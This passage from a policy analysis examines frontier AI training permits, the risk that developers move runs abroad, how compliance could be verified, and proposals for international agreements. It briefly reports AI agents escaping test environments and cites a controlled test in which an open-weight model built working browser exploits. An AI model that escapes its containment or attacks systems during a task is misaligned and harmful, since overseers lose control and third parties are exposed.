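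MONITOR comes closest to a license. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, which developers have had reason to take seriously since the June order to Anthropic. A duty to get approval before release would apply as easily to a foreign model sold to Americans as to a domestic one. Drafters would find it harder to decide whether "release" includes posting a model on a foreign website for anyone to download.

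SAFE AI would intervene earlier by allowing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Computing power is an input, so CAISI might be able to limit the size of training runs. Officials would set a general rule rather than judge each application, as they would with permits, but this is the closest the three bills come to controlling training.

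Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), discusses whether the limit would count computers abroad. If it excluded them, a company could exceed the limit in Malaysia. The tests before internal deployment would also be harder to carry out abroad. Evaluators can work inside an office in San Francisco, but a company in Paris would have to agree to let them in, and it probably would only if it wanted American customers.

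Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. CoreWeave built its Norwegian site in about 18 months, so a developer that disliked the rules would have time to prepare a foreign cluster before most of them took effect. Its model would still have to undergo the tests before being deployed in the United States.

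The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover "frontier developers", which it defines as entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention nationality or the location of the computers, but it covers only models made available or used in such commerce. A Paris startup that trained such a model in Malaysia and sold access to Americans would be a frontier developer. If it sold access only in France, the case for covering it would be much weaker. Trahan's revision may have changed these details.

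The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Independent organizations assess "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory with rich backers and no revenue would escape these duties however much it spent, and this kind of laboratory also cares least about losing American customers.

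There is a smaller gap in how the July version counts subsidiaries. The thresholds add up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a foreign subsidiary that the American parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" to the definition.

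Under the July version, Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers could train equally capable models while staying below it, and so never become frontier developers. Frontier developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), and Commerce could issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk.

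Other proposals similarly leave training unrestricted. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before the models reach the market. The separate Senate draft under negotiation in September would also require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan.

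### The state laws

State laws matter here because none of the three bills would override stronger ones. California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the computers are, and places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois has adopted a similar law.

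None of these laws requires approval for a training run, so a developer gains little by moving a run to avoid them. The laws may still help a later permit system. California's largest developers must report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials could learn about a model before anyone sells it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's choices in implementing its law are likely to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

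### When a large market can set the terms

Foreign companies often follow EU rules even outside Europe. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes this to five conditions: the market is large, its politicians want strict rules, its officials can enforce them, the rules apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and making a separate version for each market is impractical for the company.

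AI meets the condition about mobility well, because a developer can move a training run to Johor but can't move its American customers. Enforcement is less certain, because examining a leading model takes people whom developers also want to hire, and the Commission has had its full powers only since August.

Closing the home market to a model prevents a developer from training it abroad only if that market supplies enough of the model's value. In the earlier example, a developer whose application the regulator refuses still gains by training abroad unless it expects to lose more than $340 million. The model's total value to the developer, including the $207 million cost of the run, is $707 million, so the home market would have to supply more than about 48 percent of that value. A country that supplies a third of a developer's income can hurt it badly by closing its market and still not prevent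 the run.

The figure describes one invented run, but the same reasoning applies to other runs. Making approval a condition of sale works best on a developer that could get approval, because it would face the review even if it trained abroad. A developer that expects refusal will compare the cost of training with what it can earn in other markets. ByteDance, for example, earns about three-quarters of its revenue in China, so an American rule could threaten only part of the remaining quarter.

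The analogy with other products is weakest on the cost of treating markets differently. A carmaker may build every car to the strictest standard because a second production line costs too much. Similarly, a developer would rather not pay for the same training run twice, and a regulator cannot approve only the part of a run meant for American users. But once the model is trained, the developer can sell it in some countries and block it in others at almost no cost.

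Developers have several times withheld or withdrawn AI products from a market over regulatory concerns. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming image-reading models in the EU because of uncertainty over regulation. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls.

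In each case the company could keep one market closed and still offer the same model elsewhere. Italy got its changes because they were easy to make and concerned the service. A training permit would regulate how the model is trained, which is much harder to change afterwards.

### What approval at release misses

A thief can copy a model before the regulator has seen it, and an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The escapes from test environments show that this risk is real. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the escapes in asking for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

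Internal use may be the larger gap, because a company can profit from a model it never sells. A company might train a powerful model in Malaysia, use it to write software and design experiments for its researchers, and offer Americans only a weaker product. The July FRONTIER text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so this use would not count as deployment. A large developer's framework would still have to explain how the company decides on internal use. SAFE AI's tests would close the gap for any company the final law covers, if the law includes internal use abroad.

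The company could also use the foreign model to generate answers in Malaysia, then train a smaller model on them at home, below the threshold. The EU makes this harder by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data. The July FRONTIER text counts further training of an existing model, but a new model trained on another model's answers is arguably not a modification of that model. A market-access rule could cover this case by allowing the sale of a model only if every large model that contributed to it had been approved.

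Freely downloadable weights cause a different problem, because a foreign laboratory can post them on a website without seeking American customers. By the time a regulator objects, thousands of people may have copies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone could still download the weights.

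The government still has some influence over the use of such weights, because a large model needs expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs the memory of at least 35 H100s just to hold its weights. Most American users would depend on a cloud company to run it, and the rule could forbid cloud companies to offer unapproved models. The rule would do little to stop a determined group from renting the chips and loading the weights itself.

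Some developers do not need American buyers. A government may fund a model for its army or intelligence services, and an investor may support a laboratory for years before it sells anything.

Most commercial developers, by contrast, usually want customers in the richest markets, because a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $1 billion in chip rental, before salaries and failed experiments. They also need to raise money for the next run, and an investor will pay less for a company that cannot sell in the United States, even if its current model earns enough elsewhere to cover its costs. The reply is persuasive for the companies that now lead the field. It is weakest for free models, state laboratories and private use inside a company, where the developer may have no sale to lose.

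### Checking a foreign run after it has ended

A regulator that tests only the finished model does not need to know where it was trained. It can try to make the model write malicious code or help with a weapon, as it would with a model trained domestically. Checking compliance with a training permit is harder, because the regulator has to reconstruct how the model was trained after training has ended.

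Even the size of the run is uncertain. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of pre-training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A model with N = 10^12 and D = 1.7 × 10^13 took about 10^26 FLOP. The regulator can find N by examining the weights, but the weights do not record D. A developer that reported 8 trillion tokens in place of 17 trillion would bring the estimate down to about 4.8 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds computation that this formula leaves out.

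Outside records can expose a large lie about a training run. The cloud company knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 58 gigawatt-hours of electricity, based on the power use of CoreWeave's Norwegian site, and that much should appear in billing records. But neither the rental records nor the electricity bills prove what the chips were doing, and a foreign owner may refuse to hand them over.

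Yonadav Shavit proposes a more direct check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the data and code used between them. An inspector picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the training and checks that each one leads to the next checkpoint. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would catch at least one with a probability of about 95 percent:

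1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Repeating 1 percent of the example run would cost about $2 million. The inspector has to allow for small rounding differences between chips, and reinforcement learning that relied on outside websites or people may be impossible to repeat exactly. The method also works only if the developer kept the records, so the law would have to require them before the run starts.

The burden of proof can fall on the developer. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep out drugs from a foreign factory that refuses an inspection, without proving that the drugs are bad. An AI regulator could likewise reject a model that lacks a credible training record. But a training run is harder to inspect, because a drug factory is usually still operating when inspectors come, while the chips in a Johor data center may already be running another customer's model.

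Inspectors who arrive after training cannot pause a run at a dangerous checkpoint or recover stolen weights, and even a perfect training log does not show whether an employee copied the model. Someone has to be present during the run to address these risks. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors also worked at foreign sites, they could watch a run there while there was still time to stop it.

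A law could also bar the sale of any model whose developer had not applied for approval before training. Developers who want American customers would then have a reason to apply even when they train abroad, but the rule would create a problem for those who decide to enter the American market later. A Paris startup might train a model for the French market and decide a year later to sell it in the United States. If the regulator accepts late applications, other developers can also train before applying. If it does not, the startup must either apply before it knows whether it will ever sell in the United States or train a new model once it decides to.

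## Agreements that cover several countries

A foreign developer with no American customers can ignore both an American headquarters test and an American condition of sale. But it still needs a country to train in, and that country could require a permit of its own. If enough countries required one, a developer would gain little by training abroad.

### How many countries have to join

Three groups of countries could make such an agreement. The list of chip suppliers comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

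| Members | Who they are | What the agreement would miss |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | The 193 members of the United Nations | Secret runs |
| Hosts of clusters that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | At least the United States, China, Malaysia, Norway and Australia | New clusters in other countries |
| Suppliers of advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chips already installed, and chips made in China |

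Suppose every country except Country H requires a permit. Country H has a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, similar to the larger Malaysian sites and about 1 percent of the world's AI capacity. In one year, regulators elsewhere refuse ten runs of 10^26 FLOP. Country H could host all ten with about 16 percent of the site's capacity for the year. All the refused runs would then take place, even though the agreement covers about 99 percent of the world's chips.

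The outcome is different if the members stop selling chips to Country H before it builds the site. If the country has only 5,000 H100-equivalents by then, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months and one the size of Grok 4's about eight years, and few developers would wait that long.

Withholding chips achieves much less if Country H already has all 500,000, because it could still finish a 10^26 FLOP run in six days. But it would gradually lose the ability to host the largest runs. If the largest runs now use 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grow fourfold each year, one would take the site about 117 days next year and 468 days the year after. Better algorithms would partly make up for this by letting old chips train more capable models. Chip suppliers therefore have the most influence if they agree before a lax host has filled its data centers.

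### When arbitrage justifies cooperation

International agreements take years to negotiate, so governments need a reason to prefer one to a national law. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) give four possible reasons: harm crosses borders, companies can move to countries with laxer rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, or companies need compatible rules. They apply these tests to nine policy areas and find a strong case for cooperation in five, including oversight of companies that provide computing power. The case is weaker or mixed in the other four, including the distribution of chips.

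A training permit meets all four tests. An AI agent that escapes in Malaysia can attack computers in Texas, a developer refused a permit in one country can look for another host country, few regulators could judge an application, and a company with sites in three countries would rather apply once than three times.

The possibility that developers will train abroad to avoid national rules is a good reason for an international agreement only where national law can't deal with it. The United States doesn't need other countries' consent to require American companies to get approval for foreign training runs. Cooperation helps most with startups that begin abroad and developers that would leave the country if refused a permit. The designs below withhold chips mainly to enforce other rules, so the weaker case for cooperation on chip distribution doesn't necessarily count against them.

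### An international agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's plan begins with national regulation. Developers would first notify their government of large runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need advance approval. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and check whether companies and data centers met them. It could start by comparing companies' published policies with their promises, then monitor chips remotely, and later send inspectors to the largest clusters.

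A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standards. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that refused to regulate would get no more of them until it agreed to. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

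The members would also have to know where the chips went. Belfield proposes a register of transfers, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Future chips could help confirm their own location. A server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply, since a signal takes longer to reach a more distant country.

Countries would join mainly to keep buying chips. The agency would also help members use AI for research and public services, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Belfield expects the chip suppliers to cooperate because they would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country whose lax rules attract AI training, much as a tax haven attracts profits. That may be too optimistic, since the United States for years let Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia, perhaps partly because the sales helped American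 companies.

The agency would also take time to build. The IAEA started work in 1957 and did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that national regulators inspect companies, while a new International AI Organization examines the regulators and certifies countries that have adopted its minimum standards and can enforce them. One possible standard would require a license to develop any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to describe its data, training methods and hardware before starting.

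Members would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain was in an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips there. A Paris startup that trained in such a country would lose customers in every member state. Closing one market often isn't enough to deter a developer. In the earlier example, the developer that was refused a permit would have to lose 48 percent of its model's value to be deterred from training abroad. The United States alone might not account for that share, but the United States, the EU and Japan together would exceed it for many commercial developers.

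The organization could also certify only countries that wrote these trade restrictions into their own laws. Governments often hesitate to punish one another because each hopes another will bear the cost. This rule would make the punishment automatic, so a government would have to act to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

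Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. If a country does not, the FAA can bar its airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

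Countries with leading developers might prefer this plan to Belfield's, because foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. But the plan excludes military and intelligence projects, so a government could still host a dangerous run by making it part of a weapons program.

### Mutual recognition of permits

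Two regulators could also accept each other's permits. Chinese law, for example, treats a foreign aircraft certificate or pilot's license as valid if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum standards set by ICAO, which issues no licenses itself. According to Trager and colleagues, the EU has a similar rule.

If countries agreed to accept each other's permits, an American developer that wanted to train in Norway would apply to the Norwegian regulator, and the United States would accept its decision. Norwegian officials would inspect the site, which American officials can't do on their own authority. Countries would face no penalty for staying out, but they would join to spare their companies from applying separately to each regulator.

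Developers might all apply to the most lenient regulator. Common minimum standards would help, and so would a rule like the "no undercut" policy that members of existing export control groups follow, which keeps a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. Permit regulators could tell one another about refusals and agree to consult the regulator that refused a run before approving it themselves.

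There is little yet for governments to recognize in one another's rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the general-purpose AI they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Before governments could accept one another's permits, they would have to agree on which training runs needed one.

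### Identity checks by cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that the companies that own the computers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses the chips, verify what customers tell them, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks do similar work under international standards against money laundering. An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), recommends that the US government introduce such checks.

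To enforce a training permit, a cloud company would track chip use and ask large customers for their permits, as in the chip-license plan described earlier. It would also identify each customer's ultimate owner, and could shut off access if the customer exceeded the permit. It could probably recognize a training run from billing records and basic technical data, but not determine which data the customer used or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. A company that trains on its own computers would have to follow the same rules, or the largest developers would escape them.

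National regulators would supervise the cloud companies. The regulators would need common standards and shared records to catch a developer that split a training run between Norway and Australia.

*Governing Through the Cloud* says that more research is needed on how to persuade other governments to take part. The plan has no penalty for a country that refuses, so members would have to add one, such as withholding chips. Members would have a commercial reason to bring in more countries, since their cloud companies would otherwise lose customers to less demanding rivals. American companies own most of the world's AI capacity, so the United States could cover that capacity alone. Covering the two large Malaysian sites, which belong to another company, would require Malaysia's cooperation or a condition on their chips.

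### A draft treaty that bans large runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, has drafted a much stricter agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and later admit other countries:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
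| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The middle row describes a training permit, but with a threshold 10,000 times lower than 10^26 FLOP. The treaty would also ban further training of an existing model using more than 10^23 FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, a run at the 10^24 limit costs about $2 million, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

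Members of the treaty would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. Clusters small enough to stay outside these facilities could therefore carry out some runs that need approval, but hardly any banned ones. A joint technical body would watch approved runs and could pause them. Members could demand inspections of one another's sites at short notice, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence services.

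A country that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to chips and might face sanctions. If it tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would allow members to attack the project's computers and, as a last resort, its buildings. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help dismantle its ability to build superintelligence.

MIRI argues elsewhere that the treaty could work without every country, provided that members control the chips. It says outsiders could still weaken the treaty by hiring researchers from member states, developing algorithms that need fewer chips, or offering cheaper services because they spend less on safety. The treaty would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. Members could refuse to buy AI services from outsiders, and would let countries that joined use shared clusters for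 approved purposes.

The reason MIRI gives governments for joining is mainly fear of superintelligence, and a government that doesn't share that fear would see a large sacrifice with little in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), the published version of the draft, accepts that the political will does not yet exist and warns that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Governments would find a permit agreement easier to accept because it would let approved runs go ahead and could exempt clusters far larger than 16 H100s.

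### Would a lax host give up the business?

The host in the earlier example would earn about $2 billion a year from the ten refused runs at ordinary prices. Other customers would probably have rented the same chips, so the host would gain only the extra that developers paid to avoid a permit. A refused developer in the worked example would pay up to $340 million more rather than cancel the run, so ten such developers could bring in as much as $3.4 billion extra.

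That is a lot of money for one site, but a host that lost access to new chips would give up the growth of its whole AI industry and could not replace its existing chips as they aged. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which both want much larger data centers, would probably rather require permits. The threat would have less effect on a country that already had all the chips it wanted or did not believe the members would stop selling.

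### China's own chips

Huawei's site at Horinger could already finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and an agreement among the five chip suppliers would not prevent training there. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years or even decades away from making the chips it needed without foreign suppliers, but that is no longer much reassurance if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. China could also sell chips to a host that the other suppliers had cut off.

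For now, China probably has few good AI chips to spare. Its largest developers have been renting Nvidia chips abroad because they can't get enough good ones at home. This could change within a few years, which is a reason to include China in an agreement as a chip supplier as well as a host. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the hostility between the two countries and fears of Chinese spying. It could still stop a Western developer from moving to Malaysia or the Gulf, but not a Chinese developer from training at home.

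### Distrust of American control

Governments may suspect that an agreement based on chips would mainly serve the United States. Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement could cause the same kind of resentment that the Non-Proliferation Treaty causes by letting some countries keep nuclear weapons and denying them to others. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy many chips and might object to new conditions.

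He replies that US export controls already restrict sales worldwide, and that the agreement would at least give countries a way to earn access. This is more convincing for Saudi Arabia, which needs licenses now, than for Norway, which does not. Norway would be accepting a new condition on something it can already buy.

Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI companies seats on the board of their proposed organization, which could make its decisions fairer. But they expect certification to be required for chip exports without guaranteeing them, so a country could pass every test and still be refused chips for political reasons. The license exemption suggested earlier would make joining more attractive.

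### Can inspectors verify a run?

Critics doubt that inspectors could control a trained model as they control uranium, because the model is a file. Belfield answers that training it is a physical process that needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. Large sites are therefore fairly easy to find, but it is harder to tell what their chips are doing. The full MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips because remote methods may not be reliable enough.

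Governments and companies often resist such access. Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield suggests a compromise in which inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to confirm that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment.

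A high threshold makes inspection much easier because only a limited number of sites can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 325 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary data center. If regulators lower the threshold as algorithms improve, they will have many more sites to inspect.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing can happen after training, so a government could support the call without wanting a training permit.

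The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) that the leaders of Norway and Finland had proposed a global supervisory regime. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The leaders and their aides told the newspaper that the United States was reluctant to address the risks. Norway matters more here than its size suggests because it already hosts a CoreWeave cluster.

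After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China made a narrower agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel for incidents is useful after something has gone wrong. MIRI's proposed path to a treaty includes, at an early stage, both a similar channel and advance notice of large training runs. Advance notice would be a first step toward a permit.

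Pressure for a wider agreement has grown since then. In November the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On December 1, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, wanted limits on superintelligent AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress on AI governance might become politically possible only after a crisis.

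The 21 countries could start without the United States by recognizing one another's tests and refusing to admit models that had not passed. The Netherlands, whose government published their call, also has some influence over the chip supply, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines would affect future factories, not the chips that TSMC already makes. The 21 countries would need the United States to help keep Nvidia's chips from a host country with lax rules.

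## Which developers a domestic permit would screen

A permit that covered only computers in the United States would screen developers that have no practical way to train elsewhere, which today includes most American newcomers. It would not stop an unqualified developer that could pay for a cluster abroad. A permit that also applied to American companies abroad and to models sold to Americans, and that came with conditions on chips, would cover most commercial developers, but not a foreign laboratory with its own chips and no American customers.

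### Six types of developer

| Developer and example | Permit based on where the computers are | Permit based on where the developer is based | Rule based on where the model is offered | All three, plus conditions on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established US company (xAI) | Runs in the US only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US newcomer (Inflection AI) | Runs in the US only | Yes, unless it moves its parent company first | Yes, if it sells in the US | Yes, unless it moves, gives up American customers and finds older chips |
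| Foreign company that sells in the US (Mistral) | Runs in the US only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company that does not (Huawei) | Runs in the US only | No | No | Only if it needs new American chips |
| Foreign publisher of free weights (DeepSeek) | Runs in the US only | No | Covers hosted access, not downloads | Also covers runs on new American chips |
| Foreign state project (Saudi Aramco) | Runs in the US only | No | No, if the model is for its own use | Only if it needs new American chips |

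The last column assumes that the US government makes foreign data centers ask for a permit as a condition of buying new chips. This could matter a great deal for Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, because chips going to Saudi Arabia already need an export license. It would matter very little for Huawei, because US sanctions have largely shut the company out of the American market and it makes its own AI chips.

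Freely available weights are a problem mainly when the publisher is foreign. Meta has also published the weights of large models, but as an American company it would need a permit under either of the first two rules.

### Who has trained above 10^26 FLOP

Only a few developers are known or thought to have crossed the usual permit threshold, and all of them are American. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP and a table that accompanies its capabilities index.

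| Developer | Home | Model | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
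| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | United States | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Several of these models are old, and their developers may have trained larger ones since. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The most certain case is xAI's earlier model, Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26. xAI trained it in Memphis, Tennessee, so even a permit based only on location would have covered it. Most other developers don't say where they train their models.

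A permit requirement at 10^26 FLOP would have screened very few developers so far and would have missed most of the models Anthropic released this year. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that this threshold alone could miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

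Epoch AI has warned of the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models unless regulators raise it. Both can happen at once, because the largest runs keep growing while a model of any given ability takes less computation each year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, from July 2025 (149.7 against 147.1, with overlapping margins of error), but used roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

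A general threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover every developer in the table except DeepSeek, if they trained in the United States. But lowering the threshold to cover more developers also makes it easier to leave, because more foreign sites can host the runs that are refused a permit. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, and a European AI factory with 25,000 H100-equivalents could finish it in 12 days.

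Anthropic's recommendation avoids part of this problem by applying only to large developers. California's current law draws a similar line at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such a threshold makes sense for paperwork that a startup can hardly afford, but in a permit law it would exempt the inexperienced newcomers for whom a review is most useful.

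In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended in November that the state set safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training as well as before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, and a developer could avoid a California-only rule about training by using computers in Nevada.

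Who needs a permit also depends on how computation is counted. Suppose a startup makes three attempts at a model, each using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases only the last. It has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but only a third of that went into the released model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules which exclude discarded attempts let developers keep much of their work hidden from regulators. It also proposes counting the computation used to build a larger model if the developer trained on that model's answers.

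### The gain from refusing dangerous runs

Suppose the regulator refuses R runs that would otherwise have taken place at home, and that each carries one unit of risk. A share L of them takes place abroad instead, and each of those carries r units. The reduction in risk is

R − R × L × r = R(1 − Lr)

If the regulator refuses 10 runs, the share that moves abroad (L) is 0.3, and a run abroad carries twice the risk of the same run at home (r = 2), then three runs take place abroad and carry as much risk as six would have at home. The permit therefore reduces risk by the equivalent of 10 − 6 = 4 domestic runs, although seven of the ten never happen. The reduction falls to zero when Lr reaches 1, and above that the permit increases total risk.

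| Risk of a run abroad, relative to the average refused run (r) | Gain from 10 refusals if 30% reappear | Share that must reappear to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 runs | Impossible |
| 1 | 7 runs | 100% |
| 2 | 4 runs | 50% |
| 3 | 1 run | 33% |
| 4 | −2 runs | 25% |

The formula covers only refusals, but a review can also make approved runs safer. Suppose the regulator would approve another 90 runs, each with a tenth of the risk of a refused run. If 86 stay and the review cuts their risk by 20 percent, it removes as much risk as about 1.7 refused runs would carry. If the other four leave to avoid the wait and become twice as risky, that adds back 0.4. The net gain is 1.3, which brings the permit's total benefit to the equivalent of 5.3 refused runs. These numbers are invented, but they show that a permit can be worth having even if refusals achieve fairly little.

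### Is a run abroad more dangerous?

Nobody has measured r, and it could be above or below 1. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. As Anthropic's chief executive, he benefits if people believe that careful companies can build AI safely, but the point is hard to dispute. Training in Malaysia changes none of this if the same engineers follow the same procedures there.

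Training abroad usually reduces outside control over the run. No board can stop it at a worrying checkpoint, and a cluster rented in a hurry may be easier to break into than the developer's own. A developer that has given up on American customers also loses a commercial reason to care what American regulators think of the finished model.

It might even publish the weights, which would probably raise r more than anything else, because users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

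Other factors lower r. The board may tell a refused developer what was wrong, and the developer may fix some of it before training abroad. A smaller foreign cluster may limit the model's abilities or delay its completion until defenses have improved. The host country may also have its own rules, as the EU does.

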